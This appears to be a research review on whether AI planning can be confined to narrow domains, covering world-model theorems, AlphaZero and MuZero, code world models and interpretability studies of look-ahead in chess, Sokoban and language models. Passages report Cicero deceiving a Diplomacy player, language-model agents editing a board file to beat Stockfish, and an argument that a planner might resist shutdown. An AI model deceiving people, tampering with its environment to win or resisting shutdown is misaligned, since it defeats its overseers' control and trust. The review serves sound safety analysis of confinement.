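The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose that a van crossing a certain bridge gets stuck in traffic with probability 0.3. The agent has to send the van across ten times, and its first action commits it to one of two results: either at most r crossings get stuck, or more than r do. When r is 2, "more than r" is the better bet, with a 62% chance. When r is 3, "at most r" is better, with a 65% chance. A competent agent therefore switches its choice when r rises from 2 to 3, and anyone who sees the switch can infer that the probability is about 0.3. Deeper goals, with more crossings, would give a more precise figure.

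For a transition with a true probability P of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate δ of 0.1, Theorem 1 limits the error of the estimate to about 0.75 at depth n = 2, 0.11 at n = 51 and 0.03 at n = 501. The first bound is uninformative, because an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5. Greater depth can also make up for frequent failure. For an agent with only a tenth of the best achievable success rate (δ = 0.9), the bound is still 0.11 at n = 451.

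Rare events are an exception. If an event's probability P is 0.01, the error bound at n = 51 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.02, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem.

Richens and colleagues also tried this on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about failure rates. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals, so the result seems fairly robust, at least in a very small world.

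By Theorem 2, an agent's choices reveal no such model if the agent is optimal only for immediate outcomes. To choose the best next move, a scheduler may need to know that the ring road is more likely to be clear than the bridge, but not whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

Together, the theorems support part of the hypothesis. An agent can't be reliably good at a wide range of long goals in an environment unless its choices contain an accurate model of that environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with this kind of guarantee are effectively limited to domains whose workings they can feasibly learn. The theorems show that an agent's choices contain this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

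Theorem 1 gives less hope of confining a planner by restricting its goals. The proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and a model that an agent learns from them could serve many other goals in the same environment. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) demonstrates something similar with agents that were never given a model and learned only the value of each action for each goal. Its method recovers the environment's dynamics from those values, and the recovered model then works without further training for rewards that depend on different variables. Within one environment, restricting a system's goals therefore limits it less than restricting its knowledge would.

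### How far do the theorems extend?

Besides a finite, fully observed environment, Theorem 1 requires rules that never change and an agent that never acts at random. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so that the agent can return to the bridge as often as it needs to. Real deliveries don't always meet this last condition, because some changes, such as crushing a parcel, can't be undone.

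*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of these assumptions. Its result covers agents that act partly at random and environments they see only in part, as long as δ is below one half, but the guarantee is weaker. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, goals of depth 101 give an error bound of about 0.12, compared with 0.07 in the original theorem. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't randomise, choices between just two sequences of sub-goals are enough to recover a model.

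The extension to partly hidden environments is weaker than it sounds, however. Its goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. The best strategy in the proof is to pick a first action and then wander at random until the right events happen. This works because the agent has unlimited time, and Cifuentes acknowledges that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. A planner that deals with people can't see what they are thinking and usually has a deadline, so the theorem is only modest evidence about such planners.

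*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the assumptions in another way, by requiring good performance only on average over a set of tasks. To meet even this requirement, an agent that can't see everything must keep situations with clearly different prospects apart in its memory. But Nayebi points out that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test. This helps confinement, because a scheduler whose success never depended on what the manager believed would not need to model the manager's beliefs. However, a parcel's delivery often depends on whether somebody answers the door, so even a delivery scheduler's goals test some facts about people.

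To succeed in several domains, an agent also needs knowledge that distinguishes one from another. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that isn't told which domain it is in. Suppose it schedules vans in two cities, and the same orders are best delivered over the bridge in one and by the ring road in the other. To do nearly as well as possible in both, the agent must hold something different in memory in each city when it chooses the route. This requirement applies only to domains where the agent already does well, so it gives no reason to expect an agent trained in two cities to know anything about a third, or about an unrelated domain.

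### Models with gaps

A world model doesn't have to be accurate everywhere to be useful. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent can't keep its failure rate below a fixed ceiling for every goal if goals can be arbitrarily deep. The proof covers agents that choose without randomness and consider only the current state and the goal. Lu and colleagues therefore assess an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. An agent that shops online needs to know what happens when it logs in or submits an order, but it can be completely wrong about parts of the site that its tasks never reach.

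The guarantee is tighter for a transition where the agent performs well than it is in general. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the error is at most about 0.04 instead of 0.11. A planner can therefore have detailed knowledge of one part of its world and none of the rest, as confinement would require.

This would be more useful if developers could find out what a planner doesn't know. Lu and colleagues propose a procedure that compares an agent's choices with the true probability, so it can confirm that the agent knows a particular fact but can't list everything the agent knows. Developers also can't simply use a system's behaviour to infer what it believes about people if they don't know its goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a model and a goal, so behaviour can't reveal both without further assumptions.

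Partial models also make planning more practical because they leave the search fewer actions to consider. If a task takes L steps and a search considers b actions at each step, there are bᴸ possible sequences. Ten steps with 20 actions each give about ten trillion sequences, but considering only three promising actions at each step reduces that to 59,049. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, used this idea to plan for a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. A language model predicted what each action would do. When the search considered every action, it found no rewarding plan for three blocks within its limit of four simulations. When the language model first picked out the physically possible actions, the search needed 2.75 simulations on average, and the arm finished in about five steps.

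However, if a task needs an action that the partial model leaves out, the narrowed search will never solve it. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore propose giving the excluded actions a small probability, which their method adjusts to suit each task. This makes the planner more reliable, which is useful for a robot that might otherwise get stuck. But it also lets the planner go outside its narrow domain, removing the strict limit that someone trying to confine it would want.

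### Writing a new model on demand

Even if a planner can plan only for what its world model covers, that limit may not last, because the model can grow. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, for example, learned its own model of each game instead of receiving the rules. Language models can now also write world models as ordinary computer programs.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and records of five sample games, in which the players had moved at random. Gemini wrote a Python program that listed the legal moves, calculated the result of each, and recognised when the game was over. Other software tested this program against the sample games and sent any errors back to Gemini, until the program passed every test or the process reached a set limit. A standard search algorithm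 then used the program as its world model to simulate 1,000 continuations before each move.

They tried this on ten games, including four they invented so that Gemini could not have seen them in training. The system matched or beat Gemini playing directly in nine of the ten. In the five games with no hidden information, it also did about as well as a search that used the game's true rules.

The method struggled with gin rummy, a card game with a complicated scoring procedure. After 500 calls to Gemini, the program predicted only about three-quarters of new game events correctly. The program still beat Gemini, but Lehrach and colleagues attributed this to Gemini's poor play.

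Adding a domain in this way can be very cheap. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the experiment with tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, and the paper's experiments cost about $2 in total. At Connect Four, its system won 29 games to 1 against the same language model playing directly. But as the title indicates, a program can pass every check on its predictions and still lose. One likely reason is that the checks use sampled games, while a strong search seeks out positions that rarely occur in them.

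Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, went further by not giving the agent the rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out how each game works. Rodionov's agent wrote a Python model of each game, checked it against what had happened so far, simplified it, and used it to plan. The instructions were the same for every game and contained no information about any of them. The agent fully solved 8 of the 25 public games with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 15 with the later GPT-5.5.

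In these systems, the search can plan in a new game as soon as the language model has written a program that models it. The search is limited to the world model it has, but the whole system is limited only by what the language model can describe and test. A developer who kept the search unchanged and checked the current world model would therefore learn little about what the system could plan later.

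Games are an unusually easy case, though, because they have definite rules, and a program's predictions are either right or wrong. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) argues that, besides discovering a world's rules, an agent has to represent what it can't currently see and update its beliefs as evidence arrives. Nobody can write down the rules governing a manager's behaviour the way Gemini wrote down those of Connect Four, and five sample conversations would not be enough to check them.

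### Knowledge that is already there

A language model can predict how managers will behave without writing a program about them, because it has already been trained on a great deal of text about people. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* explains how text prediction could teach a system about actions and their results, even though nobody designed it for that purpose. If a story says that a scheduler asked for another hour, predicting the next sentence takes some idea of how managers respond. If the story instead starts with the manager agreeing to wait, predicting the explanation takes some idea of what might have persuaded the manager. The same training can therefore teach a system both what follows from an action and which action would bring about a result.

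That account plausibly explains how the knowledge gets in, but it doesn't measure how good the knowledge is. A system may know a lot about people and still be poor at making plans that involve them. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes the world models of current language-model agents as implicit and fragmented across the model's weights, its instructions, stored documents and other software. Khetarpal and colleagues had trouble with unrestricted search, which also suggests that a language model's knowledge may be too unreliable for long plans unless something directs it.

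Fragmentation makes such a model less reliable and also harder to limit. In the loading-bay example, a programmer can read the whole world model and confirm that no manager appears in it. A language model's knowledge of managers has no such clear location, and it overlaps with knowledge the system needs to read emails or understand a customer's complaint. Developers could try to withhold some of this knowledge, but they would have to avoid making the system worse at the work they want it to do.

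Limited knowledge therefore confines planning best when the planner has a fixed, hand-written model of a small world, but such planners were never likely to plan against anyone. Relying on limited knowledge offers much less protection with a language-model agent, which starts out knowing something about people and can learn more from every reply to its emails.

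## What do superhuman game-playing systems show?

AI planning first became much better than human planning in board games, which are among the narrowest domains a planner can have. In October 2015, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became the first to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. Less than two years later, a successor beat the world's top-ranked player. People who hope to confine AI planning often cite these programs because they plan extremely well within a game but can't plan anything else.

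### How AlphaZero plans

AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) only by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that works with a tree search. For a given position, the network assigns each move a probability that reflects how promising it looks, and estimates the result of the game as a value between −1 and 1.

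The search looks ahead by running simulations. Each simulation follows a line of possible moves from the current position until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update its estimate of every move that led there.

To decide which line to follow, the search has to balance moves that have done well against moves it has hardly tried. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the rule for AlphaZero's successor, MuZero. At each position, a short search follows the move with the highest value of roughly

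Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value so far (on a scale from 0 to 1), P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves from that position. Suppose the search has tried move A 80 times and move B 20 times. A has an average value of 0.60 and a probability of 0.5, while B has 0.55 and 0.3. A scores about 0.68 and B about 0.73, so the next simulation tries B, although A has done better so far. In a match, AlphaZero plays whichever move its simulations tried most often.

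Training starts from a network with random settings, which plays both sides. After each game, the training process adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the game's actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), v is the result the network predicted, π is the share of simulations that the search gave to each move, and p is the network's own probability for that move. There is also a small penalty for large connection strengths. The network gradually learns to predict results and to guess immediately what the search needed 800 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better guesses and finds better moves still. Some of the benefit of looking ahead therefore ends up stored in the network, which makes it harder to tell planning from memory.

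| Program | Match or publication date | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | October 2015 | Fan Hui, European Go champion | Won 5–0 |
| AlphaGo | March 2016 | Lee Sedol, Go champion | Won 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | May 2017 | Ke Jie, top-ranked Go player | Won 3–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | Won 100–0 |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | Stockfish, chess program | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
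| AlphaZero | December 2017 | Elmo, shogi program | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| AlphaZero | December 2018 | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| AlphaZero | December 2018 | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games |
| AlphaZero | December 2018 | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% of games |

In the 2018 matches, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, instead of the one minute per move used in 2017. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero's strength depended heavily on its network's ability to select which lines to examine, an ability that was specific to chess.

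### What people supplied by hand

AlphaZero learned its strategy without human help, but its designers gave it a perfect simulator of the game's rules. Its search used the simulator to work out the position after each move, recognise when a game had ended and score the result. The designers also matched the network's inputs and outputs to the shape of the board. In chess, the network's output was limited to a fixed list of 4,672 encoded moves, and the program ruled out any that were illegal in the current position.

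In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) objected to DeepMind's description of these systems as learning from a blank slate. He pointed out that programmers had also built in the tree search and a type of network suited to recognising the same pattern in different parts of a board. He thought the results showed how powerful learning can be when people build in the right things beforehand.

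MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in November 2019, avoids part of this objection by learning its own model of each game. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another part takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third part estimates the value of each hidden state and the most promising moves from it. These predictions let the search look ahead without using the game's rules.

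Training requires only that the hidden state support accurate predictions of rewards, values and good moves. It doesn't have to describe the board, and it can leave out anything that has no effect on these three things. This helps with confinement, because training doesn't push the model to represent the opponent's mood or the electricity supply unless they affect the score.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained it on 57 Atari video games, and it beat the previous best learning system in 42 of them. Each training example followed the model for only five steps, yet in Go the search kept improving with up to 100 times as much search time as in training. Limiting the steps in each training example therefore didn't limit planning to that length, partly because MuZero learns its value estimates in board games from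 the final result.

MuZero was still given a list of legal moves for the current position, though not for imagined ones, and was still told who had won each real game. It could also practise on the real game, as AlphaZero did when it played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours. Losing those games did no harm. A system learning to negotiate with suppliers couldn't practise so quickly or so safely.

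### Three senses of "narrow"

The method behind AlphaZero is fairly general. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and network design for all three games, with almost no adjustment for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method can be both general and strong. MuZero's method covered a wider range of games, including single-player games and games that award points along the way.

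But each trained network played only its own game. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for chess, shogi and Go, each starting from random parameters, so the results are no evidence that skill at one game helps with another. A network can be narrow even within its game. Marcus noted that a Go network could not play on a board of a different size without retraining, or choose moves that would deliberately lose territory.

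That last example shows that a retargetable search doesn't make the whole system retargetable. A programmer could change the scoring rule slightly so that AlphaZero's search aimed to lose territory instead of win the game. But the network would still rate positions by how likely they were to lead to a win, and would keep directing the search towards moves that are good for winning. The program would need new training to be good at losing territory.

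Finally, neither the method nor the trained networks include any model of the world outside the game. A chess network has no information about tournaments, computers or the people who built it. People who call AlphaZero narrow may mean that it lacks this outside knowledge or that each network plays only one game. Only the lack of outside knowledge keeps the program from making plans about people, so a single network that played a thousand board games would still have no way to plan a deception.

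### From games to safe planners

AlphaZero shows that superhuman planning in one domain doesn't require planning ability in others. Arbital observes that as a chess program becomes much stronger than people, descriptions such as "it likes to control the centre" stop being useful, and the best way to predict its play is to expect winning moves. So even extremely strong optimisation can stay confined to one game. An optimist might infer that developers could build similar planners for engineering or medicine and expect them to stay within their subjects too.

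Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued that even a chess program might try to acquire resources or resist being switched off, because this would help it win. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post from a research project at Utrecht University, replies that this is impossible by definition. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of chess positions it searches, so no amount of computing power would lead it to consider anything else. The post accepts that a program with a wider search space would be different, and says it would be unsurprising if a military drone that could identify and kill people killed its opponent after being taught chess.

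*Chess bots do not have goals* goes further and argues that a chess program isn't really trying to win. It doesn't look for weaker opponents or object when someone makes an illegal move, and training wouldn't favour such behaviour, because any part of the network used to model the outside world would be wasted. In the discussion below the post, a MIRI employee disagreed, arguing that chess programs do pursue goals and are safe because they have so few possible actions that someone could check them all beforehand. The employee guessed that most theorem provers would be safe too, even under strong optimisation, though that would depend on how they worked.

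A small set of actions seems to be only part of the explanation. Someone could check that each of the 4,672 moves is harmless, but with 30 choices at each of 40 turns there are about 10⁵⁹ ways to play a game. A program that understood its opponent's psychology could choose a sequence of individually harmless moves to make a person angry or convince them to bet money. AlphaZero cannot plan this because its search contains only chess positions. A short list of actions would be much weaker protection against a planner with more knowledge.

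A more serious problem with the inference is that narrowness is no disadvantage in a board game. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called games "a very, very unusual thing" in remarks that Mind Matters (2021) quoted from *Quanta Magazine*. In chess and Go, both players can see everything relevant, and no outside knowledge is needed to find the best move. AlphaZero's training therefore did not reward broader planning ability, so its narrowness is weak evidence about tasks in which wider knowledge would help. A hospital scheduler, for example, might do better if it could predict which patients will miss appointments.

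Narrow planners such as AlphaGo Zero can't reason about blackmail, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that they will prevent a catastrophe, because he expects people to build broader systems too. Still, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he writes that he is happy for AI to pursue an objective single-mindedly when it is playing chess or designing computer chips.

Confined planners could still be useful in his chip example, since chips are worth a great deal of money. If many valuable problems can be stated as precisely as a chip layout, AlphaZero is good evidence that planners for those problems could be both excellent and narrow. It is much weaker evidence about problems that nobody can state completely, and someone else could still build a broader system.

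### Did AlphaGo Zero favour general architectures?

AlphaGo Zero also revived Yudkowsky and Hanson's 2008 dispute over whether general architecture or accumulated knowledge matters more to AI progress. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that the program was evidence for his side. It was stronger than its predecessors despite having a simpler design and discarding centuries of human Go knowledge. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to far surpassing human players. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but thought that if progress depended on many specialised parts, even narrow systems should not have advanced like this.

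Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that were superhuman at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was an impressive addition, but most practical software still solved problems by combining tools in complicated ways, and one more tool was weak evidence about whether a few tools would eventually be enough. He thought the complexity of systems with broad abilities would be better evidence.

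AlphaGo Zero was strong evidence that a system could master Go without human knowledge of the game, and AlphaZero soon did the same for chess and shogi. But each system needed a simulator that could generate unlimited experience, so neither showed that a simple architecture could replace knowledge where experience is scarce. If a general method can produce a strong specialist without first producing a generalist, developers also have an easy way to build narrow planners, which helps confinement.

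### When winning depends on people

Diplomacy is a harder case because its players have to persuade each other. Seven players each control a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Promises aren't binding, but winning without help is very hard. Self-play alone would prepare a program poorly for playing with people, since it might develop customs that no human shares.

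In November 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, an AI system trained on tens of thousands of online games of Diplomacy and the players' conversations during them. A planning module used the board and the conversations to predict what each player would do, then chose moves for Cicero and moves to seek from its partner. A language model wrote messages to fit those plans. In 40 anonymous online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

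Meta designed Cicero to be largely honest. But in a 2023 survey of AI deception, Park, Goldstein and colleagues described a game of Diplomacy in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea and then told England that it would defend England there. Cicero needed a model of the other players because its success depended on what they would do. A task can therefore require skill at influencing people even when it has a small board and a short rulebook.

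Cicero nevertheless gives some reason to think that planning can be confined. Its planning module chose among Diplomacy moves and predicted people's Diplomacy moves, and nothing suggests that it could plan how to influence anyone's life outside the game. A planner's model of people can be narrow if the designers restrict what it predicts. Cicero's language model had broader training, which began with text from the internet, but the planning module used it mostly to communicate about the game.

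### One agent in many worlds

DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, extended world-model learning to more than 150 tasks, including video games and simulated robots, using the same settings for all of them. It practises inside its learned model, which predicts the results of actions. It was the first system to collect diamonds in the building game *Minecraft* without human examples, a task that requires many steps in sequence, such as making tools and digging underground. However, DreamerV3 trains a new network for each task, so although its method is more general than AlphaZero's, each network is no less specialised.

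Google DeepMind's SIMA agents come closer to using one network for many games. They see a video game's screen, use a virtual keyboard and mouse, and follow instructions in ordinary language. In 2024, DeepMind reported that a SIMA agent trained on several games did better than agents trained on only one. On a game it hadn't trained on, the agent did nearly as well, on average, as a specialist trained on that game. But most of the instructions, such as turning left or climbing a ladder, took only about ten seconds to carry out, so these results are better evidence of shared skill at seeing and moving than of shared planning.

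SIMA 2, released in November 2025, added Gemini, which lets the agent reason about a goal and break it into steps. Its task completion rate was roughly double its predecessor's, and it could act in games it hadn't trained on and in worlds that another AI model had just generated. DeepMind said SIMA 2 still struggled with very long tasks. Gemini already contained a great deal of knowledge from outside games, so we can't conclude that SIMA 2's breadth came from practice at games.

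### General models at the chessboard

Carlini (2023) explains in *Playing chess with large language models* that until September 2023, a learning system could play chess well only if someone had designed it to play games. Then OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model that played good chess without being designed for games. Progress after that was uneven. OpenAI's o3 won a tournament for general models in August 2025, beating xAI's Grok 4 four games to none in the final, but Magnus Carlsen, commenting on the match, estimated o3's rating at only about 1200, roughly that of a casual club player. AI has advanced a great deal since, so these results are a poor guide to how well the newest models play.

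Stockfish, a specialised program, had a rating of about 3650 on a computer chess list in November 2026, though ratings from different lists aren't strictly comparable. A general model with access to a computer can run Stockfish instead of having to match it unaided. It can also write a model of a game for a standard search to use, as Gemini did for Lehrach and colleagues. A general model's chess strength without tools may therefore be a poor guide to how well an agent built on it can play.

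Access to a computer also gives a game-playing system options beyond legal moves. In early 2025, Palisade Research asked language-model agents to win against the chess engine Stockfish and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. Some agents, including one based on OpenAI's o1-preview, edited the file that stored the board position to give themselves a winning position. AlphaZero could not have found this plan, because its model of the game did not include files and it could only choose chess moves.

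## How can planning be told apart from stored heuristics inside a network?

The network inside Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on AlphaZero's method, can play chess very well without a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess when it processes each position once and picks a move. It may be working out internally what would follow from each move, or it may have stored so many heuristics that it rarely needs to.

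Good play doesn't show whether a network is planning or using stored heuristics. A player can find a knight fork, which attacks two pieces at once, by recognising the shape it makes on the board. Thousands of such rules together might choose the same moves as a search in nearly every game. Testing the network on unfamiliar positions is of limited help, because a good heuristic also works in new positions. Some networks play better when they have extra time to think, which is more suggestive of planning, but a set of heuristics that corrects its first guess could also benefit from extra time. Tests that rename a puzzle's symbols have a similar weakness, since they too measure only the system's behaviour.

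### Reading a network's activity and changing it

Researchers can also look at a network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. A probe is a program that learns to predict some fact from these numbers. If a probe could use a delivery scheduler's activations at eight in the morning to predict which van would leave at noon, those activations would already contain information about the later choice. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one might work out the schedule itself. Researchers therefore often train the same kind of probe on a network with random settings and check that it does much worse.

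A probe can detect information in a network but can't show that the network uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the model's output many steps ahead, though the task needs no planning.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses particular activations in making a choice. Researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one detail, such as whether a bridge is open, then copy the activations at one place in the network from the second run into the first. If the network now picks a different route, those activations affected its choice. Two related methods are ablation, which sets some activations or connections to zero, and steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations.

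The chess studies measure the effect as a change in log odds. If the network gives the correct move a probability p, its log odds are

ln( p / (1 − p) ).

A fall of 1.5 takes a probability of 50% down to 18%.

### Look-ahead in Leela

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best continuation. They kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version of it didn't. In many of these, Leela has to give up a piece on the first move, the opponent captures it on the second, and the point of the sacrifice becomes clear on the third. For patching, they looked for small changes to the board that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that the test targeted whatever Leela had detected and the weaker network had missed.

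Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues found that the square where the third move would land was unusually important for choosing the first. Patching that square's activations in one of the middle layers reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered one and the first move's destination, averaged only 0.55.

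They also traced how the information travels. Networks like Leela's contain attention heads, which copy information from one position to another. One head often copied information from the third move's square to the first move's. Cutting that single link reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads linked squares that are one knight, bishop or rook move apart, apparently to compute what a piece could do after the third move. A probe correctly identified the third move's square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random settings.

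This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that seemed to require looking ahead, so the results don't show how often Leela does it in an ordinary game. They also followed only the best line of play and did not test whether Leela compares that line with others.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used 609 puzzles in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two good first moves. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, as expected if it were comparing the two. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead to the fifth move and, very weakly, to the seventh, counting both players' moves.

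The mechanism was quite specialised, with one attention head mattering most when a line ended in checkmate and another mattering more when it didn't. But the first head seemed to do the same job for the third and fifth moves whenever the pattern of captures was the same, so parts of the method are reusable within chess. Cruz could not say whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. It may be both, because a network could recognise promising lines by their patterns and still choose its move by where those lines lead.

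Leela can also find the right move and then not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded the move that Leela ranked highest after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output was a different move. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, look-ahead seemed to work normally. For example, a probe could still identify the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in puzzles Leela solved.

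The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela's last layers had learned a general preference for safety. To test this, they steered Leela to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered Leela solved 519 that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

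Heuristics and look-ahead can therefore exist in the same network and compete to determine its output. This is a problem for behavioural tests of confinement. If a scheduler failed at a task outside its intended domain, developers could not be sure that it was unable to plan the task, because part of the network might have found a plan that a learned heuristic then overrode.

### How a Sokoban network builds a plan

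Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error. Its designers gave it no world model or search procedure, though it repeats its internal computation three times before each move.

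Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the network would next push a box off it and from which direction the player would next step onto it. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and to change them when problems arose. When the researchers made the player stand still for five turns, the decoded plan predicted the player's later moves more accurately, which suggests that the network improved its plan during those turns.

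One test of whether the plan mattered used 200 levels in which the player had a short and a long route, and 200 in which a box did. It altered the network's activations to make the network plan the long route. Altering the last layer worked 98.8% of the time for the player and 80.6% for the box, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random alterations of the same size. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), in a revised version, objects that most of these levels were too simple to need long-term planning. It reports causal effects on standard hard levels too, but only with a more precise way of editing the activations.

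Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain in much more detail how a network of this type builds its plan. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. The researchers identified 59 as path channels, in which a high number on a square means roughly "a box here will go right" or "the player will go up from here". Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the network's solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

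The network extends a route with small sets of weights called plan-extension kernels. If a square is marked "right", a kernel marks the next square to the right as well, and other kernels let the route turn. Walls produce negative numbers, which travel back along a blocked route and erase it. Where two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. In effect, the network has learned part of a world model and a way of searching it. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same basic structures in four other networks they trained separately.

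These plans have a limited length. The network trained on 10 by 10 boards, including the outer wall. On a much larger board, its plans faded after about 10 to 15 squares. The researchers then multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2, without further training. On one type of winding level, the largest board the network could solve grew from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. On another type, it had solved a 20 by 20 board but failed at 30 by 30. After the change, it could solve a 40 by 40 board.

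A rough calculation shows why such a small change could matter. Suppose a plan keeps 85% of its strength with each square it extends, so that only 9% is left after 15 squares. Multiplying 0.85 by 1.2 gives 1.02, so the plan would no longer fade. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives 1.19, which would make the plan 14 times as strong after 15 squares. The 85% is invented and the real network is more complicated, but something similar seems to happen in practice. The paper's main text gives the successful factor as 1.4, but its detailed account gives 1.2 and shows a network with the larger factor stuck in a loop while the rest of its activations change chaotically.

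Training had made this network's plans last only as long as small boards required, and a simple adjustment made them last considerably longer. Its short horizon was therefore not a firm limit on its ability. A developer relying on such a limit would need to know how easily somebody could remove it.

### Do language models plan their words?

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so they could choose each one without planning ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes that a model is planning a word only if it represents the word in advance and this representation influences the words leading up to that word.

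The best-known example comes from research that Anthropic published in 2025, summarised in *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026). Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". At the end of that line, before starting the next, the model already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending, and it then wrote about hunger "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote about hunger as "a powerful habit" instead, so the intervention changed the middle of the line as well as the rhyme. However, this evidence came from a few examples in one private model.

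Later studies of open models disagree about how common such planning is. Hanna and Ameisen gave models from the Qwen-3 family sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly, a model has to write "an" before it writes "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually did this, while the two smallest always wrote "a". The researchers then found the internal features that represented "accountant" and similar planned words. When they made these features five times as strong, models that had previously failed wrote "an" much more often.

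Couplets were harder. Hanna and Ameisen could steer the larger models towards a new rhyme in about 40% of cases, but the words the steered models wrote before it did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach. The models seemed to represent the sound they needed but do little to set it up until near the end of the line, when they sometimes prepared a short phrase such as "in the night".

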